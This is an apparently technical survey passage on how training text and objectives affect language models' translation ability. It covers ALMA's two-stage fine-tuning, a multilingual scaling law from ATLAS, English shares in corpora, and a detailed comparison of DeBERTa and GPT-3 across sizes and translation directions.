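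Xu and colleagues first tried the traditional method of training on parallel text alone, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on between 10,000 and 20 million English-Russian sentence pairs. The COMET score was highest with 10,000 to 100,000 pairs and then fell. With 20 million pairs, the model did no better than one of the same design that had started from random weights, so the extra pairs had apparently overwritten what Llama 2 had already learned about Russian. BLEU rose throughout, which they attribute to the training pairs and test sentences covering similar subjects.

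Their alternative had two stages. In the first, Llama 2 continued its ordinary next-token training on monolingual web text. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 20 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter version on 12 billion. A sixth of the text was in English, to keep the model from forgetting English. The researchers divided the rest among the other five languages by Lample and Conneau's rule, with an α of 1/6. As a result, Icelandic made up 8% of the text used, though it accounted for only about 0.15% of the non-English words available.

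The second stage fine-tuned the model on about 58,000 human-translated sentence pairs from older WMT test sets and FLORES. The model trained on these pairs twice, and only its predictions of the translation counted towards the loss.

### What each stage contributed

Xu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with only one stage at a time. The table gives averages over the five languages.

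| Training after Llama 2 | Into English, BLEU | Into English, COMET | Out of English, BLEU | Out of English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.43 | 77.16 | 13.86 | 68.88 |
| Translations only | 29.39 | 80.00 | 22.17 | 76.52 |
| Monolingual text only | 28.49 | 80.32 | 26.35 | 84.73 |
| Monolingual text, then translations | 34.02 | 84.08 | 29.89 | 86.49 |

Training on monolingual text alone raised the BLEU score for translation from English by 12.5 points, and training on translations alone raised it by 8.3. For translation into English, the gains were 2.1 and 3.0 points. A model that already writes English well has less to gain from non-English text when English is the target language.

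The gains over the unchanged Llama 2 are partly misleading, because that model was tested without examples and often failed to translate. The problem was worst in the 13-billion-parameter version. It once responded to an English sentence it was meant to translate into Russian with a comment from a programming forum, beginning "I'm voting to close this question as off-topic". Its average score for translating out of English was 9.50 BLEU, but an instruction in the target language raised this to 20.65, and five good examples raised it to 20.95. The best version of ALMA scored 31.87, so about half of the apparent improvement came from getting the model to attempt the task.

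Comparing the two versions trained on the translations avoids most of this problem, since both had learned the task. In this comparison, the monolingual text added 7.7 BLEU for translation out of English and 4.6 for translation into English.

Icelandic benefited most. ALMA's training raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's BLEU scores from 1.33 to 25.71 for translation into Icelandic and from 10.98 to 35.26 for translation from Icelandic into English. Icelandic alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain into English. Llama 2 already translated well from German, and its BLEU score there fell slightly, from 30.42 to 29.49, while COMET rose by about one point.

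The first billion tokens of monolingual text supplied about two thirds of the gain that came from 20 billion. In translation out of English, the model trained without monolingual text scored 22.17 BLEU, the one that received 1 billion tokens before the translations scored 27.24, and the one that received 20 billion scored 29.89. Training on the first billion tokens took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors.

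The quality of the translations mattered too. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human translations with randomly chosen WMT pairs, the second stage lowered the COMET score for translation out of English from 84.73 to 83.15. Filtering had helped Qorib and colleagues little, but they used their pairs during pretraining, when a model still has to learn the correspondence between languages. In Xu and colleagues' second stage, the pairs mainly taught the model to use what it had already learned, so bad examples could do more harm.

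ALMA's results don't prove that a model can learn to match languages from purely monolingual text. The first-stage text came from ordinary web pages, which could have included translations, as PaLM's corpus did. Llama 2 had also already trained on a large web corpus.

In 2023 the best version of ALMA was competitive with much larger systems. Translating from English, it averaged 31.87 BLEU, compared with 30.92 for the largest version of Meta's translation system NLLB (54 billion parameters) and 32.17 for the better of two GPT-3.5 models. Translating into English, ALMA scored 35.82, NLLB 28.95 and GPT-3.5 37.36. Large general models were then still weaker than specialised ones in some less common languages. GPT-3.5 matched NLLB from English into German but trailed it by 5.4 points into Icelandic, where ALMA beat both.

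### Changing the objective during fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues also tested whether next-token prediction was the best objective for learning from translations. They fine-tuned MPT, another 7-billion-parameter causal model, to translate Russian into English using three different objectives. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second let the model use the whole prompt in both directions before writing the translation. The third combined the second with span corruption, in which the model restores missing stretches of text.

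Fine-tuning on 100,000 sentence pairs improved MPT when the objective was next-token prediction, but made it worse with either alternative. With 5 million pairs, all three objectives gave similar results. This is weak evidence about the objectives in general, because MPT had already been pretrained with next-token prediction. But it does suggest that changing the objective after pretraining can keep a model from benefiting from a small set of translations.

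### A scaling law for adding languages

XGLM and ALMA show that more foreign text helps, but not how much a model needs. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, derived one for models that train on several languages, using results from models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and mixtures of up to 50 languages:

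L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and corpus became, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results.

The two exponents on K describe the effect of adding languages. Longpre and colleagues estimated φ at 0.11, which is positive because more languages have to share the same parameters, raising the loss. Training on one language also improves the model in others, so it needs less text in each to reach the same loss. This makes ψ negative, and they estimated it at −0.04.

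Suppose a developer wants to multiply the number of languages by r without making any of them worse. The cheapest way to do so, according to the law, is

new model size = old size × r^(φ/α)

new total tokens = old total × r^(1 + ψ/β)

For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model has to be 1.4 times as large and the corpus 2.74 times as large. Take a model with 2 billion parameters that trained on 100 billion tokens in 8 languages, or 12.5 billion tokens per language. To cover 32 languages equally well, it would need 2.8 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens, or about 8.6 billion per language. Each language would get 32% less text. The cost of computation, which is roughly proportional to size times tokens, would rise by a factor of

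1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.8

The need for a larger model almost cancels the compute saved by shared learning, so total compute grows nearly in proportion to the number of languages.

This law treats all languages alike, but some combinations work better than others. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much training on one language helps or hinders another in models with 2 billion parameters. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages and French for 16. Languages helped each other more when they shared a script, which fits GPT-3's success with Catalan. Larger models suffered less from unhelpful combinations.

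The law also assumes that every language supplies an equal part of the corpus, which few developers would choose. More importantly, it predicts loss, not translation quality. The experiments on parallel text showed that a model can predict text in two languages well and still translate badly, so a model trained on a corpus that satisfies the equation could still be a poor translator.

### How much English a corpus can hold

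In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and used two methods to raise the English share of the training data from 0% towards 100%.

In one set of models, the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other languages. The average loss in those languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. In the other set, every model received 90 billion non-English tokens, and the researchers added varying amounts of English. The other languages were largely unaffected, even when English made up 60% of 225 billion tokens.

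The same 60% English share therefore did harm when it displaced non-English text, but almost none otherwise. A model needs enough training text in each language, whatever that text's share of the corpus.

The order in which languages were introduced had little effect. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models on English alone for the first quarter of training, or on English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, before adding the rest. The losses in the other languages followed different paths but ended at about the same level. They also tried Russian in place of English as the main language in a corpus of Slavic languages. Combining the two worked best. Separately, they worked about equally well until the main language made up more than half of the text, beyond which Russian was slightly better.

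### The cost in English

Training on many languages left XGLM weaker in English. On eight English tests of common sense and question answering, it scored 10.9% lower on average than the GPT-3 model of similar size when neither was given examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues suggest that XGLM was trained on too little English text, that 30 languages had to share its parameters, and that its web text may have been of lower quality than GPT-3's books and Wikipedia.

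Foroutan and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of English is a major cause. In another experiment, they kept English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When they drew the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they upsampled the rarer languages, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

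This may still fit Longpre and colleagues' finding that every added language hurts performance, because in their experiments an extra language took text away from all the others, whereas here English kept its 40 billion tokens. The natural proportions also gave most of the added languages very little text, so the model used little of its capacity on them. When upsampling gave them more, the model did get slightly worse at English, as expected from the positive φ in the scaling law.

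Replacing a small share of English training text with foreign text seems to do little harm to a model's English. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that devoting 5% to 10% of a corpus to other languages or to computer code had no broad effect on English tests with no examples in the prompt. That proportion was common at the time and is close to GPT-3's.

The quality of the non-English text also affects how well a model does in English. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of how to select text for a 20-trillion-token multilingual corpus, compared models trained on the same English text plus either carefully selected or unselected text in a second language. Careful selection improved English test scores by an average of 1.2%, with gains for 12 of the 13 second languages tested. The comparison had no model trained only on English, so it doesn't show whether adding a second language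 improves English.

### The mixtures of more recent models

Not every later model had as large a share of non-English training text as XGLM and BLOOM. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, were not in English, close to the share in GPT-3. They add that developers of commercial models have published very little about how they choose their language mixtures, although most major models are now meant for use in many languages.

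Corpora have grown so much that even a small non-English share can be a lot of text. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, the size of the one in *UberWeb*, 8% would be 1.6 trillion tokens. XGLM's non-English text, 67.4% of its corpus, was 337 billion. But if the rarer languages kept their natural proportions, Swahili and Burmese would still be a tiny part of the larger corpus. A developer who wanted good translation into them would then have to upsample them or add text later, as Xu and colleagues did for Icelandic.

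## DeBERTa against GPT-3: a masked model trained on clean English text

Almost all the models in the preceding sections were causal, so their results show how training text affects translation but not how much the training objective matters. DeBERTa is a masked language model that Microsoft released in June 2020, a month after GPT-3. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) designed it for tasks such as classifying sentences and finding answers in a passage. After fine-tuning, its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the first single model to beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tests.

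Samuel later ran this version on the tests OpenAI had used for GPT-3, using prompts and no further training. It translated worse in all six directions than a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters. Samuel believes this was at least partly because DeBERTa's training text was almost entirely English, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of masked training.

### Making a masked model write

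Samuel's way of getting DeBERTa to write, outlined earlier, is to put blanks where the continuation should go. To translate the German sentence used earlier, the program would give DeBERTa this text, usually after one or more worked examples:

```
German: Der alte Hund schläft unter dem Tisch. English: ____ ____ ____ (end of text)
```

It then repeats three steps:

1. DeBERTa gives every possible token a probability of filling the first blank. Suppose the most probable is "The".
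2. The program writes "The" in the first blank and ignores the model's guesses for the other two.
3. It adds another blank before the end marker, so that three blanks again follow the last word.

The process stops when DeBERTa produces the symbol that separates lines in the prompt. As OpenAI did for GPT-3, the program keeps the four most probable partial translations at each step instead of only one.

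The end marker is needed because every text in DeBERTa's training had one. But if only one blank comes before it, whatever fills the blank also finishes the text, so DeBERTa is more likely to predict a full stop or some other ending. Extra blanks leave room for the sentence to continue. Samuel chose three because DeBERTa's training had hidden runs of up to three tokens. With one worked example, DeBERTa scored 22.4 BLEU from German into English with two blanks, 23.7 with three and 23.9 with four.

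An older technique, Gibbs sampling, starts with a full-length answer made of blanks or random words and re-predicts the words one at a time, using the text on both sides. This seems closer to a masked model's training, but after 500 rounds it scored only 2.6 starting from blanks and 1.6 starting from random words. It often repeated a word over and over or produced fragments that made sense individually but not together. Part of the problem may be that it picked each word at random from the 100 most probable, whereas Samuel's method searches for the most probable sentence.

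Generating text by filling in blanks is slow in DeBERTa because each new token changes the representation of every other token, so the program has to recalculate them all at each step. A causal model can store its calculations for earlier tokens and reuse them.

### What the two models trained on

GPT-3's corpus contained about 690 gigabytes of text, and 7% of its words were non-English. DeBERTa's corpus, which Samuel describes as "relatively small and clean", contained 78 gigabytes of text from the English Wikipedia, BookCorpus, OpenWebText and Stories.

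That description appears to be wrong for the version Samuel tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Pengcheng He and colleagues used the 78-gigabyte corpus for smaller versions of DeBERTa. They report training the larger version on 160 gigabytes of text, which also included the news collection CC-News.

The difference matters because CC-News supplied about 90% of the non-English text in RoBERTa's corpus, which came from the same five sources. The table gives Blevins and Zettlemoyer's counts for the three languages in the translation tests. The word counts are estimates based on RoBERTa's average number of tokens per word in each language.

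| Language | Tokens without CC-News | Tokens with CC-News | Words with CC-News | Words in GPT-3's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.9 million | 10.1 million | 5.6 million | 3.6 billion |
| German | 3.4 million | 37.8 million | 18 million | 2.9 billion |
| Romanian | 1.4 million | 30.2 million | 15 million | 308 million |

DeBERTa's corpus was therefore less clean than Samuel assumed, but it had far less non-English text than GPT-3's, which contained roughly 650 times as much French, 160 times as much German and 20 times as much Romanian.

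DeBERTa processed a trillion tokens, which would be about 35 passes through its 160-gigabyte corpus, while GPT-3 processed 300 billion. According to Samuel, DeBERTa's training took 8.0 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.4 × 10²¹ for the GPT-3 model of similar size. A lack of computation therefore can't explain why DeBERTa translated worse. However, DeBERTa learned from only half as many predictions as GPT-3.

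### The translation scores

Samuel used the same test sets as OpenAI and compared the results with GPT-3's SacreBLEU scores. The few-shot prompts contained 64 examples for GPT-3 and 16 for DeBERTa.

| Direction | GPT-3, one example | DeBERTa, one example | Gap | GPT-3, 64 examples | DeBERTa, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 25.8 | 23.7 | 2.1 | 30.5 | 25.1 |
| French to English | 27.0 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 32.2 | 24.5 |
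| Romanian to English | 26.8 | 17.7 | 9.1 | 30.1 | 18.9 |
| English to German | 13.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 17.7 | 6.6 |
| English to French | 19.3 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
| English to Romanian | 10.3 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 4.1 |

Without an example, neither model scored above 4 in any direction, so those scores mostly show that the models failed to attempt the task. The paper gives GPT-3's average with one example as 18.8, but the six scores average 20.4. DeBERTa's average is 13.8.

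With one example, the average gap was

into English: (2.1 + 3.5 + 9.1) / 3 = 4.9

out of English: (8.0 + 9.6 + 7.8) / 3 ≈ 8.5

The difference is larger in relative terms. DeBERTa achieved 92% of GPT-3's score from German into English but only 40% from English into German.

A lack of non-English training text would produce this pattern. GPT-3 in Catalan and the English-only models in the PaLM experiment had also seen little text in the foreign language, and they too were much worse at translating out of English than into it.

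Romanian fits this pattern less well. With CC-News included, DeBERTa's corpus had three times as many Romanian tokens as French ones, yet DeBERTa translated Romanian much worse than French in both directions. When translating into English, DeBERTa also trailed GPT-3 most in Romanian, the language in which the two models' corpora differed least.

One possible reason is that the Romanian text contained few translations. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found none in the 200 CC-News lines they read, and Romanian news articles alone would do little to help a model match Romanian words with English ones. French also shares more vocabulary with English than Romanian does. The scores would be easier to explain if Samuel were right about the smaller corpus, because Romanian was the rarest of the three languages in it. But He and colleagues state the larger figure and list CC-News among the sources.

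### Choosing an answer and writing one

DeBERTa was not weaker than GPT-3 overall. Samuel compared them on four groups of tests, and the table splits the question-answering group by whether the model chose an answer or wrote one. Each prompt included one example. Translation scores are BLEU, and the others are mainly percentages of correct answers.

| Tests | What the model does | GPT-3 | DeBERTa |
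|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Chooses | 57.8 | 68.4 |
| Completing stories and resolving pronouns | Chooses | 65.9 | 72.8 |
| Common sense and school science | Chooses | 53.3 | 52.7 |
| Factual questions without a passage | Writes | 13.7 | 7.3 |
| Translation | Writes | 20.4 | 13.8 |

On SuperGLUE, DeBERTa came within half a point of the full GPT-3, which scored 68.9 with 175 billion parameters. SuperGLUE is in English, so this result is compatible with the data explanation that the model did well where it had enough training text and badly where it didn't. But DeBERTa also matched or beat GPT-3 in every group of tasks where it chose between answers, and lost in both groups where it had to write. That suggests masked training, or the improvised method it used to write, is a cause.

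DeBERTa has an advantage when it chooses. For each candidate answer, Samuel hid one token at a time, together with the next two, and added up the results:

score = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | the text with wᵢ, wᵢ₊₁ and wᵢ₊₂ hidden)

The model could therefore use the text after the three hidden tokens, as it did in training. Hiding two extra tokens kept the later pieces of a long word from giving away the earlier ones.

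Samuel measured how much this helped on ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE test in which the model decides which name belongs in a gap in a news summary. DeBERTa chose correctly 87.1% of the time, compared with 84.1% for GPT-3. When Samuel scored the same candidates from left to right, with the text set up as it is for writing, DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 77.2%. DeBERTa thus lost its lead when it could no longer look ahead, even though the test requires no foreign text. It can't look ahead when translating either, because the rest of the translation hasn't been written yet.

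Given one example, DeBERTa correctly answered 14.3% of the English quiz questions in TriviaQA, and GPT-3 answered 26.5%. Samuel attributes such results to the masked training objective. During training, a masked model can often find a fact in the text around the blank, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights.

The same argument could apply to vocabulary, since masked training often lets a model guess "dog" without using "Hund". If so, DeBERTa would have learned fewer translations than a causal model trained on the same text. But the quiz results can't establish this, because GPT-3's larger corpus presumably contained more facts as well as more foreign text.

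### Models trained on identical text

Training a masked model and a causal model on the same text separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the data. Two studies did this in 2025, but neither tested translation.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built the Ettin models, pairs of masked and causal models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same design and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens for most sizes and about 667 billion for the largest. They differ only in training objective and in whether each token can draw on the text after it. The researchers used Samuel's method, with three blanks, to generate text from the masked models.

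They also continued training finished models of each kind with the other objective. This stage used 50 billion tokens, or a third of that for the largest models. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions the models answered correctly without being given examples.

| Training | 400 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 18.3 | 29.3 |
| Masked | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Masked, then causal | 13.3 | 13.1 |
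| Causal, then masked | 7.7 | 14.9 |

The larger masked model answered about a quarter as many questions correctly as its causal counterpart. DeBERTa's poor results on factual questions can therefore be explained without a difference in training text, and the same could be true of some of its deficit in translation.

The third row helps show whether masked models stored fewer facts or only have trouble writing them down. If writing were the only problem, a second stage of causal training should have closed most of the gap. It closed 58% of the gap at 400 million parameters but only 25% at 1 billion. Some of that gain may have come from facts in the additional text. The larger model's second stage was shorter and may have been too short for it to learn to write well, but the result supports Samuel's view that masked training stores fewer facts.

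The Ettin results also cast doubt on whether DeBERTa beat GPT-3 on the English tests because of its masked objective. Given no examples, DeBERTa outscored GPT-3 by 62.0 to 54.7 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a text. On the same test, the largest causal Ettin model outscored its masked counterpart by 62.9 to 52.3. DeBERTa's longer training may explain more of its lead than masking does.

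Weller and colleagues write that masked models did better on SciQ, a set of science questions, but two columns in their table appear to be swapped for the causal models. If they are switched back, the causal model leads by 93.8 to 64.5. The masked models did keep an advantage after fine-tuning. The largest masked model scored 91.8% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 89.9% for the causal one.

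In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on English web text. They fine-tuned every model before testing it on classification, labelling names, finding answers in a passage and document search, so their results don't directly measure how well the models write. Masked training generally gave better results than causal training by the end, at 100 billion tokens.

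The causal models were ahead, however, for about the first 24 billion tokens of training in classification and question answering, and for about twice as long in document search. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that causal training could suit languages with little available text, but they leave multilingual training for later work. If the advantage extends to small amounts of foreign text in an English corpus, a causal model would have learned more French than DeBERTa from the same stray French pages. The effects of scarce French text and masked training would then compound, so neither would account for a fixed share of the gap.

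### Other differences between the tests

DeBERTa and GPT-3 were given different prompts. OpenAI's equals-sign format didn't work for DeBERTa with one example, so Samuel labelled each sentence with the name of its language. The labels make the target language more explicit, and PaLM almost always answered in the right language when given five examples in that format. A poor prompt therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although a format Samuel didn't try might have suited DeBERTa better.

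DeBERTa's tokeniser also turns line breaks into spaces, so Samuel replaced each line break with a visible code, which DeBERTa had to produce to end its answer. With one example, the prompt showed the code used this way only once or twice, so DeBERTa may sometimes have kept generating text after the translation, which lowers BLEU. Samuel doesn't report how often this happened, or how often the output was in the wrong language.

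The number of examples can't explain the one-shot gap, since both models had one, but it complicates the few-shot comparison, where GPT-3 had 64 and DeBERTa had 16. GPT-3 gained about 4.5 points over its one-shot score and DeBERTa gained 1.3, and the average gap grew to 8.1 points into English and 11.7 out of English. DeBERTa had trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens, whereas Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a limit of 2,048. Sixteen pairs of ordinary sentences take up roughly a thousand tokens, so most of DeBERTa's few-shot prompts were probably longer than anything it had trained on.

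DeBERTa can handle long texts to some extent. Samuel hid a six-digit number in a collection of essays, and DeBERTa could find it in texts well over 512 tokens long. But its SuperGLUE scores fell once the prompts contained eight or more examples, which Samuel attributes mainly to their length. The one-example scores are therefore a fairer comparison, since those prompts normally fit within 512 tokens. Even with one example, DeBERTa was far behind GPT-3 in translation out of English.

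The tokeniser is unlikely to have put DeBERTa at a disadvantage. According to the release notes for *DeBERTa*, the version with 1.5 billion parameters replaced GPT-2's tokeniser with a new one built from the training text. Its vocabulary has 128,000 entries, more than twice as many as GPT-3's, so it probably splits foreign words into fewer pieces. This isn't certain, because the training text was so heavily English.

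However, writing a word in several pieces may be harder for a masked model. Samuel gave DeBERTa a definition of an invented vegetable, the "yalubalu", and asked for a sentence about it. DeBERTa wrote about "very big yambolula", perhaps because the tokeniser had split the word. The tokeniser would also split many Romanian words.

In English, writing with blanks worked reasonably well. When Samuel asked the models to correct bad English, DeBERTa changed "Janet broke Bill on the finger" to "Janet broke Bill's finger", while the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT repeated the mistake. Samuel gives only a few such examples, but together with the scores of nearly 24 for translation from French and German into English, they show that the method can produce usable sentences. Samuel compared different numbers of blanks only for translation from German into English, so the method may work less well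 in other languages.

The effect of repetition is harder to assess. In 35 passes through the corpus, DeBERTa would have processed about 1.1 billion Romanian tokens, while GPT-3's 308 million Romanian words would come to roughly 620 million. But DeBERTa saw the same 15 million words on every pass, so its Romanian text was much less varied, and it had to predict only about 160 million of the tokens. Samuel suggests that masked models may benefit more from repeated text than causal models do, because many masked models have trained on dozens of repetitions. No experiment has tested whether this holds for a language that makes up a fraction of a percent of the corpus.

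### GPT-2 as a rough control

GPT-2 was a causal model with about as many parameters as DeBERTa. Its training text was filtered to leave only English, and overlapped with DeBERTa's through OpenWebText. If masked training were the main reason DeBERTa translated badly, GPT-2 should have done better. The table compares both with the GPT-3 model of similar size on the WMT 2014 French test set. Neither OpenAI nor Samuel makes this comparison, which combines results from separate experiments.

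| Model | Objective | Non-English text | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Causal | Traces | 5 | 11.5 |
| DeBERTa, 1.5 billion parameters | Masked | Traces | 9.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | Causal | 7% of words | 19.3 | 27.0 |

GPT-2 got about half DeBERTa's score in both directions, so a causal objective wasn't enough to make a model of this size translate well. The GPT-3 model was slightly smaller than GPT-2 and had the same objective and tokeniser, but its score into French was nearly four times GPT-2's. Non-English training text is an obvious candidate explanation for the difference.

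The comparison has several flaws:

- The DeBERTa and GPT-3 scores come from SacreBLEU, but the GPT-2 scores don't.
- GPT-2 chose the most probable token at each step, while the other two models searched among four partial translations.
- The prompts had different formats, and GPT-2's contained several examples, while the scores for the other two models are for one.
- DeBERTa's corpus was about four times as large as GPT-2's. If it included CC-News, it also had about four times as much French.
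- GPT-3's corpus was larger and more varied in English too, so foreign text wasn't the only thing that changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The scoring script and search method probably can't account for the 12-point gap between GPT-2 and DeBERTa in French-to-English translation, but DeBERTa's additional training text might. It's possible that DeBERTa did better despite its masked objective, and that a causal model trained on the same corpus would have done better still.

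A shortage of foreign text probably explains much of DeBERTa's weakness in translation out of English. The causal GPT-2 had the same weakness, and it was smaller in GPT-3, which had the same objective and a similar number of parameters. Masked training probably also contributed, since it can greatly weaken a model's ability to write answers from memory even when the training text is identical, as it was for the Ettin models. Samuel's experiment can't show how much each contributed.

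Samuel mentions XLM-RoBERTa, a masked model with 10.7 billion parameters trained on many languages, but left it out partly because its multilingual training would have complicated the comparison with GPT-3. Testing it could help show whether a masked model trained on plenty of non-English text can write in other languages, although its 512-token limit would allow only short prompts.

The Ettin models offer a cleaner test of the training objective. Weller and colleagues have released all of them, along with the training text in the order the models processed it. Researchers could therefore run the WMT tests on each pair without training new models, and could count the French, German and Romanian text in the corpus directly. The models were trained mainly on English and have at most 1 billion parameters, so both members of a pair might translate out of English too poorly for their scores to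 show a difference, but the larger ones should be able to translate into English.

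## DeBERTa and GPT-3 at several sizes: how the gap changes

With about 1.5 billion parameters, DeBERTa translated worse than GPT-3 in all six directions. Samuel judged from smaller versions of both models that their translation improves at a similar rate as they grow.

That overall gap combines the effect of masked training with the effect of a corpus containing little non-English text, and it averages over translation into and out of English. The differences between architectures (network designs), corpora and translation directions may change differently with model size.

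### Average scores at four sizes

Samuel tested four versions of DeBERTa with one worked example in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues had done the same with eight versions of GPT-3. The table pairs each DeBERTa with the GPT-3 model closest to it in size. The scores are SacreBLEU averages over translation between English and each of French, German and Romanian. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

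| DeBERTa parameters | GPT-3 parameters | DeBERTa, BLEU | GPT-3, BLEU | Gap | DeBERTa as a share of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 125 million | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 0.4 billion | 350 million | 3.1 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 26% |
| 0.9 billion | 760 million | 11.2 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 60% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 67% |

Neither of the smallest models could translate, so the tiny gap between them is uninformative. Over the other three sizes, the gap narrowed by two points.

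To compare rates of improvement, the gain has to be divided by the number of times the model doubled in size:

gain per doubling = (later score − earlier score) / log₂(later size / earlier size)

Between 0.35 and 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 gained 8.7 points over 1.9 doublings, or 4.6 points per doubling. DeBERTa gained 5.6 points per doubling between 0.4 and 1.5 billion. When the smallest models are included, GPT-3 gained more per doubling, 5.8 points to DeBERTa's 3.5. GPT-3 had already begun to translate at 0.35 billion parameters, while DeBERTa had barely started at 0.4 billion, so which model improves faster depends mostly on where the comparison begins. These scores are compatible with Samuel's claim that the rates are similar, but four scores per model, one of them close to zero, can't establish it.

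The DeBERTa versions also differ in more than size, because the largest has a bigger corpus and a new tokeniser. The 0.9-billion-parameter version appears from its size to belong to the newer series. If it does, DeBERTa's biggest jump, from 3.1 to 11.2, coincided with the addition of CC-News to its corpus. By Blevins and Zettlemoyer's counts, CC-News would have given it about 3.5 times as much French and over 20 times as much Romanian. But its French-to-English score rose more (13.2 points) than its Romanian-to-English score (11.7 points), so the extra foreign text was probably not the main cause.

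### Translation into English improves first

Splitting the averages by direction shows two different trends.

| Parameters, DeBERTa and GPT-3 | Into English: DeBERTa | Into English: GPT-3 | Gap | Out of English: DeBERTa | Out of English: GPT-3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion, 125 million | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 billion, 350 million | 5.9 | 16.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
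| 0.9 billion, 760 million | 19.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 billion, 1.3 billion | 21.6 | 26.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 14.3 | 8.5 |

Between the second and third rows, the gap for translation into English fell by more than half, while the gap for translation out of English grew by half. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall average fell only slightly.

The delay is clear in French, where DeBERTa began to translate into French at about the size where its gains in translating from French slowed down. Between 0.4 billion and 0.9 billion parameters, its French-to-English score rose from 8.7 to 21.9, while its English-to-French score rose only from 0.3 to 4.6. At 1.5 billion, the score into English rose by just 1.6 more points, while the score into French more than doubled to 9.7.

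The models can also be compared by how large a GPT-3 would have to be to match each DeBERTa. For translation into English, interpolating between GPT-3's scores gives about 170, 470 and 600 million parameters for the three larger DeBERTas, which were therefore 1.9 to 2.5 times the size of an equally good GPT-3. For translation out of English, the two largest were about five times the size. This supports Samuel's claim in one sense, since DeBERTa may improve with size much as GPT-3 does but need a larger model to reach each score. The estimates are rough because GPT-3's scores rose steeply between 125 and 350 million parameters, and there is no version between those sizes to show how they rose.

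### GPT-3 above 1.3 billion parameters

GPT-3 continued to improve at larger sizes, but more slowly. These scores are again for one example.

| GPT-3 parameters | Into English | Out of English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 30.2 | 19.7 | 25.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 32.6 | 22.7 | 27.7 |
| 13 billion | 34.2 | 24.7 | 29.5 |
| 175 billion | 35.9 | 28.8 | 32.3 |

From 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, the average gain was 1.7 points per doubling, compared with 4.6 from 350 million to 1.3 billion.

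DeBERTa, which Samuel chose because it was the largest openly available English masked model, has no scores above 1.5 billion parameters. Its existing scores don't reliably predict how a larger version would compare with GPT-3. A straight line through the scores at 0.4 and 1.5 billion parameters, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches 31.2 at 13 billion, which would beat GPT-3. A line through the scores at 0.9 and 1.5 billion reaches only 24.6, well below GPT-3's score. Both lines assume that DeBERTa's improvement wouldn't slow with size as GPT-3's did. A larger model might also need more text, and DeBERTa's training had already repeated its corpus about 35 times.

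GPT-3's larger versions show how the gap between translating into and out of English changes with model size when the corpus stays the same. The scores with 64 examples are better for this comparison, because the largest model did unusually badly from German into English with one example. Between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's advantage in translating into English shrank from 6.1 to 1.5 points for French, but only from 12.8 to 12.1 for German and from 17.2 to 15.5 for Romanian.

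Increasing model size therefore doesn't reliably close the gap between translation directions. BLOOM's gap also narrowed with size, but that test covered only French. The amount of training text can't fully explain why French behaved differently, since GPT-3's corpus had nearly as much German. German's many word endings may be part of the reason, because BLEU doesn't count a word with the wrong ending as a match.

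### The same model with more and less text

Comparing French with Romanian is also a rough test of how the effect of scarce text changes with model size. Every version of GPT-3 was trained on the same corpus, which had far more French than Romanian.

For translation into English, the shortage of Romanian training text had no visible effect once GPT-3 could translate at all. Its Romanian score was within a point of its French score from 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and above the French score at every larger size. For translation out of English, GPT-3 scored 9.0 to 10.1 points lower in Romanian than in French in all six versions from 760 million to 175 billion parameters.

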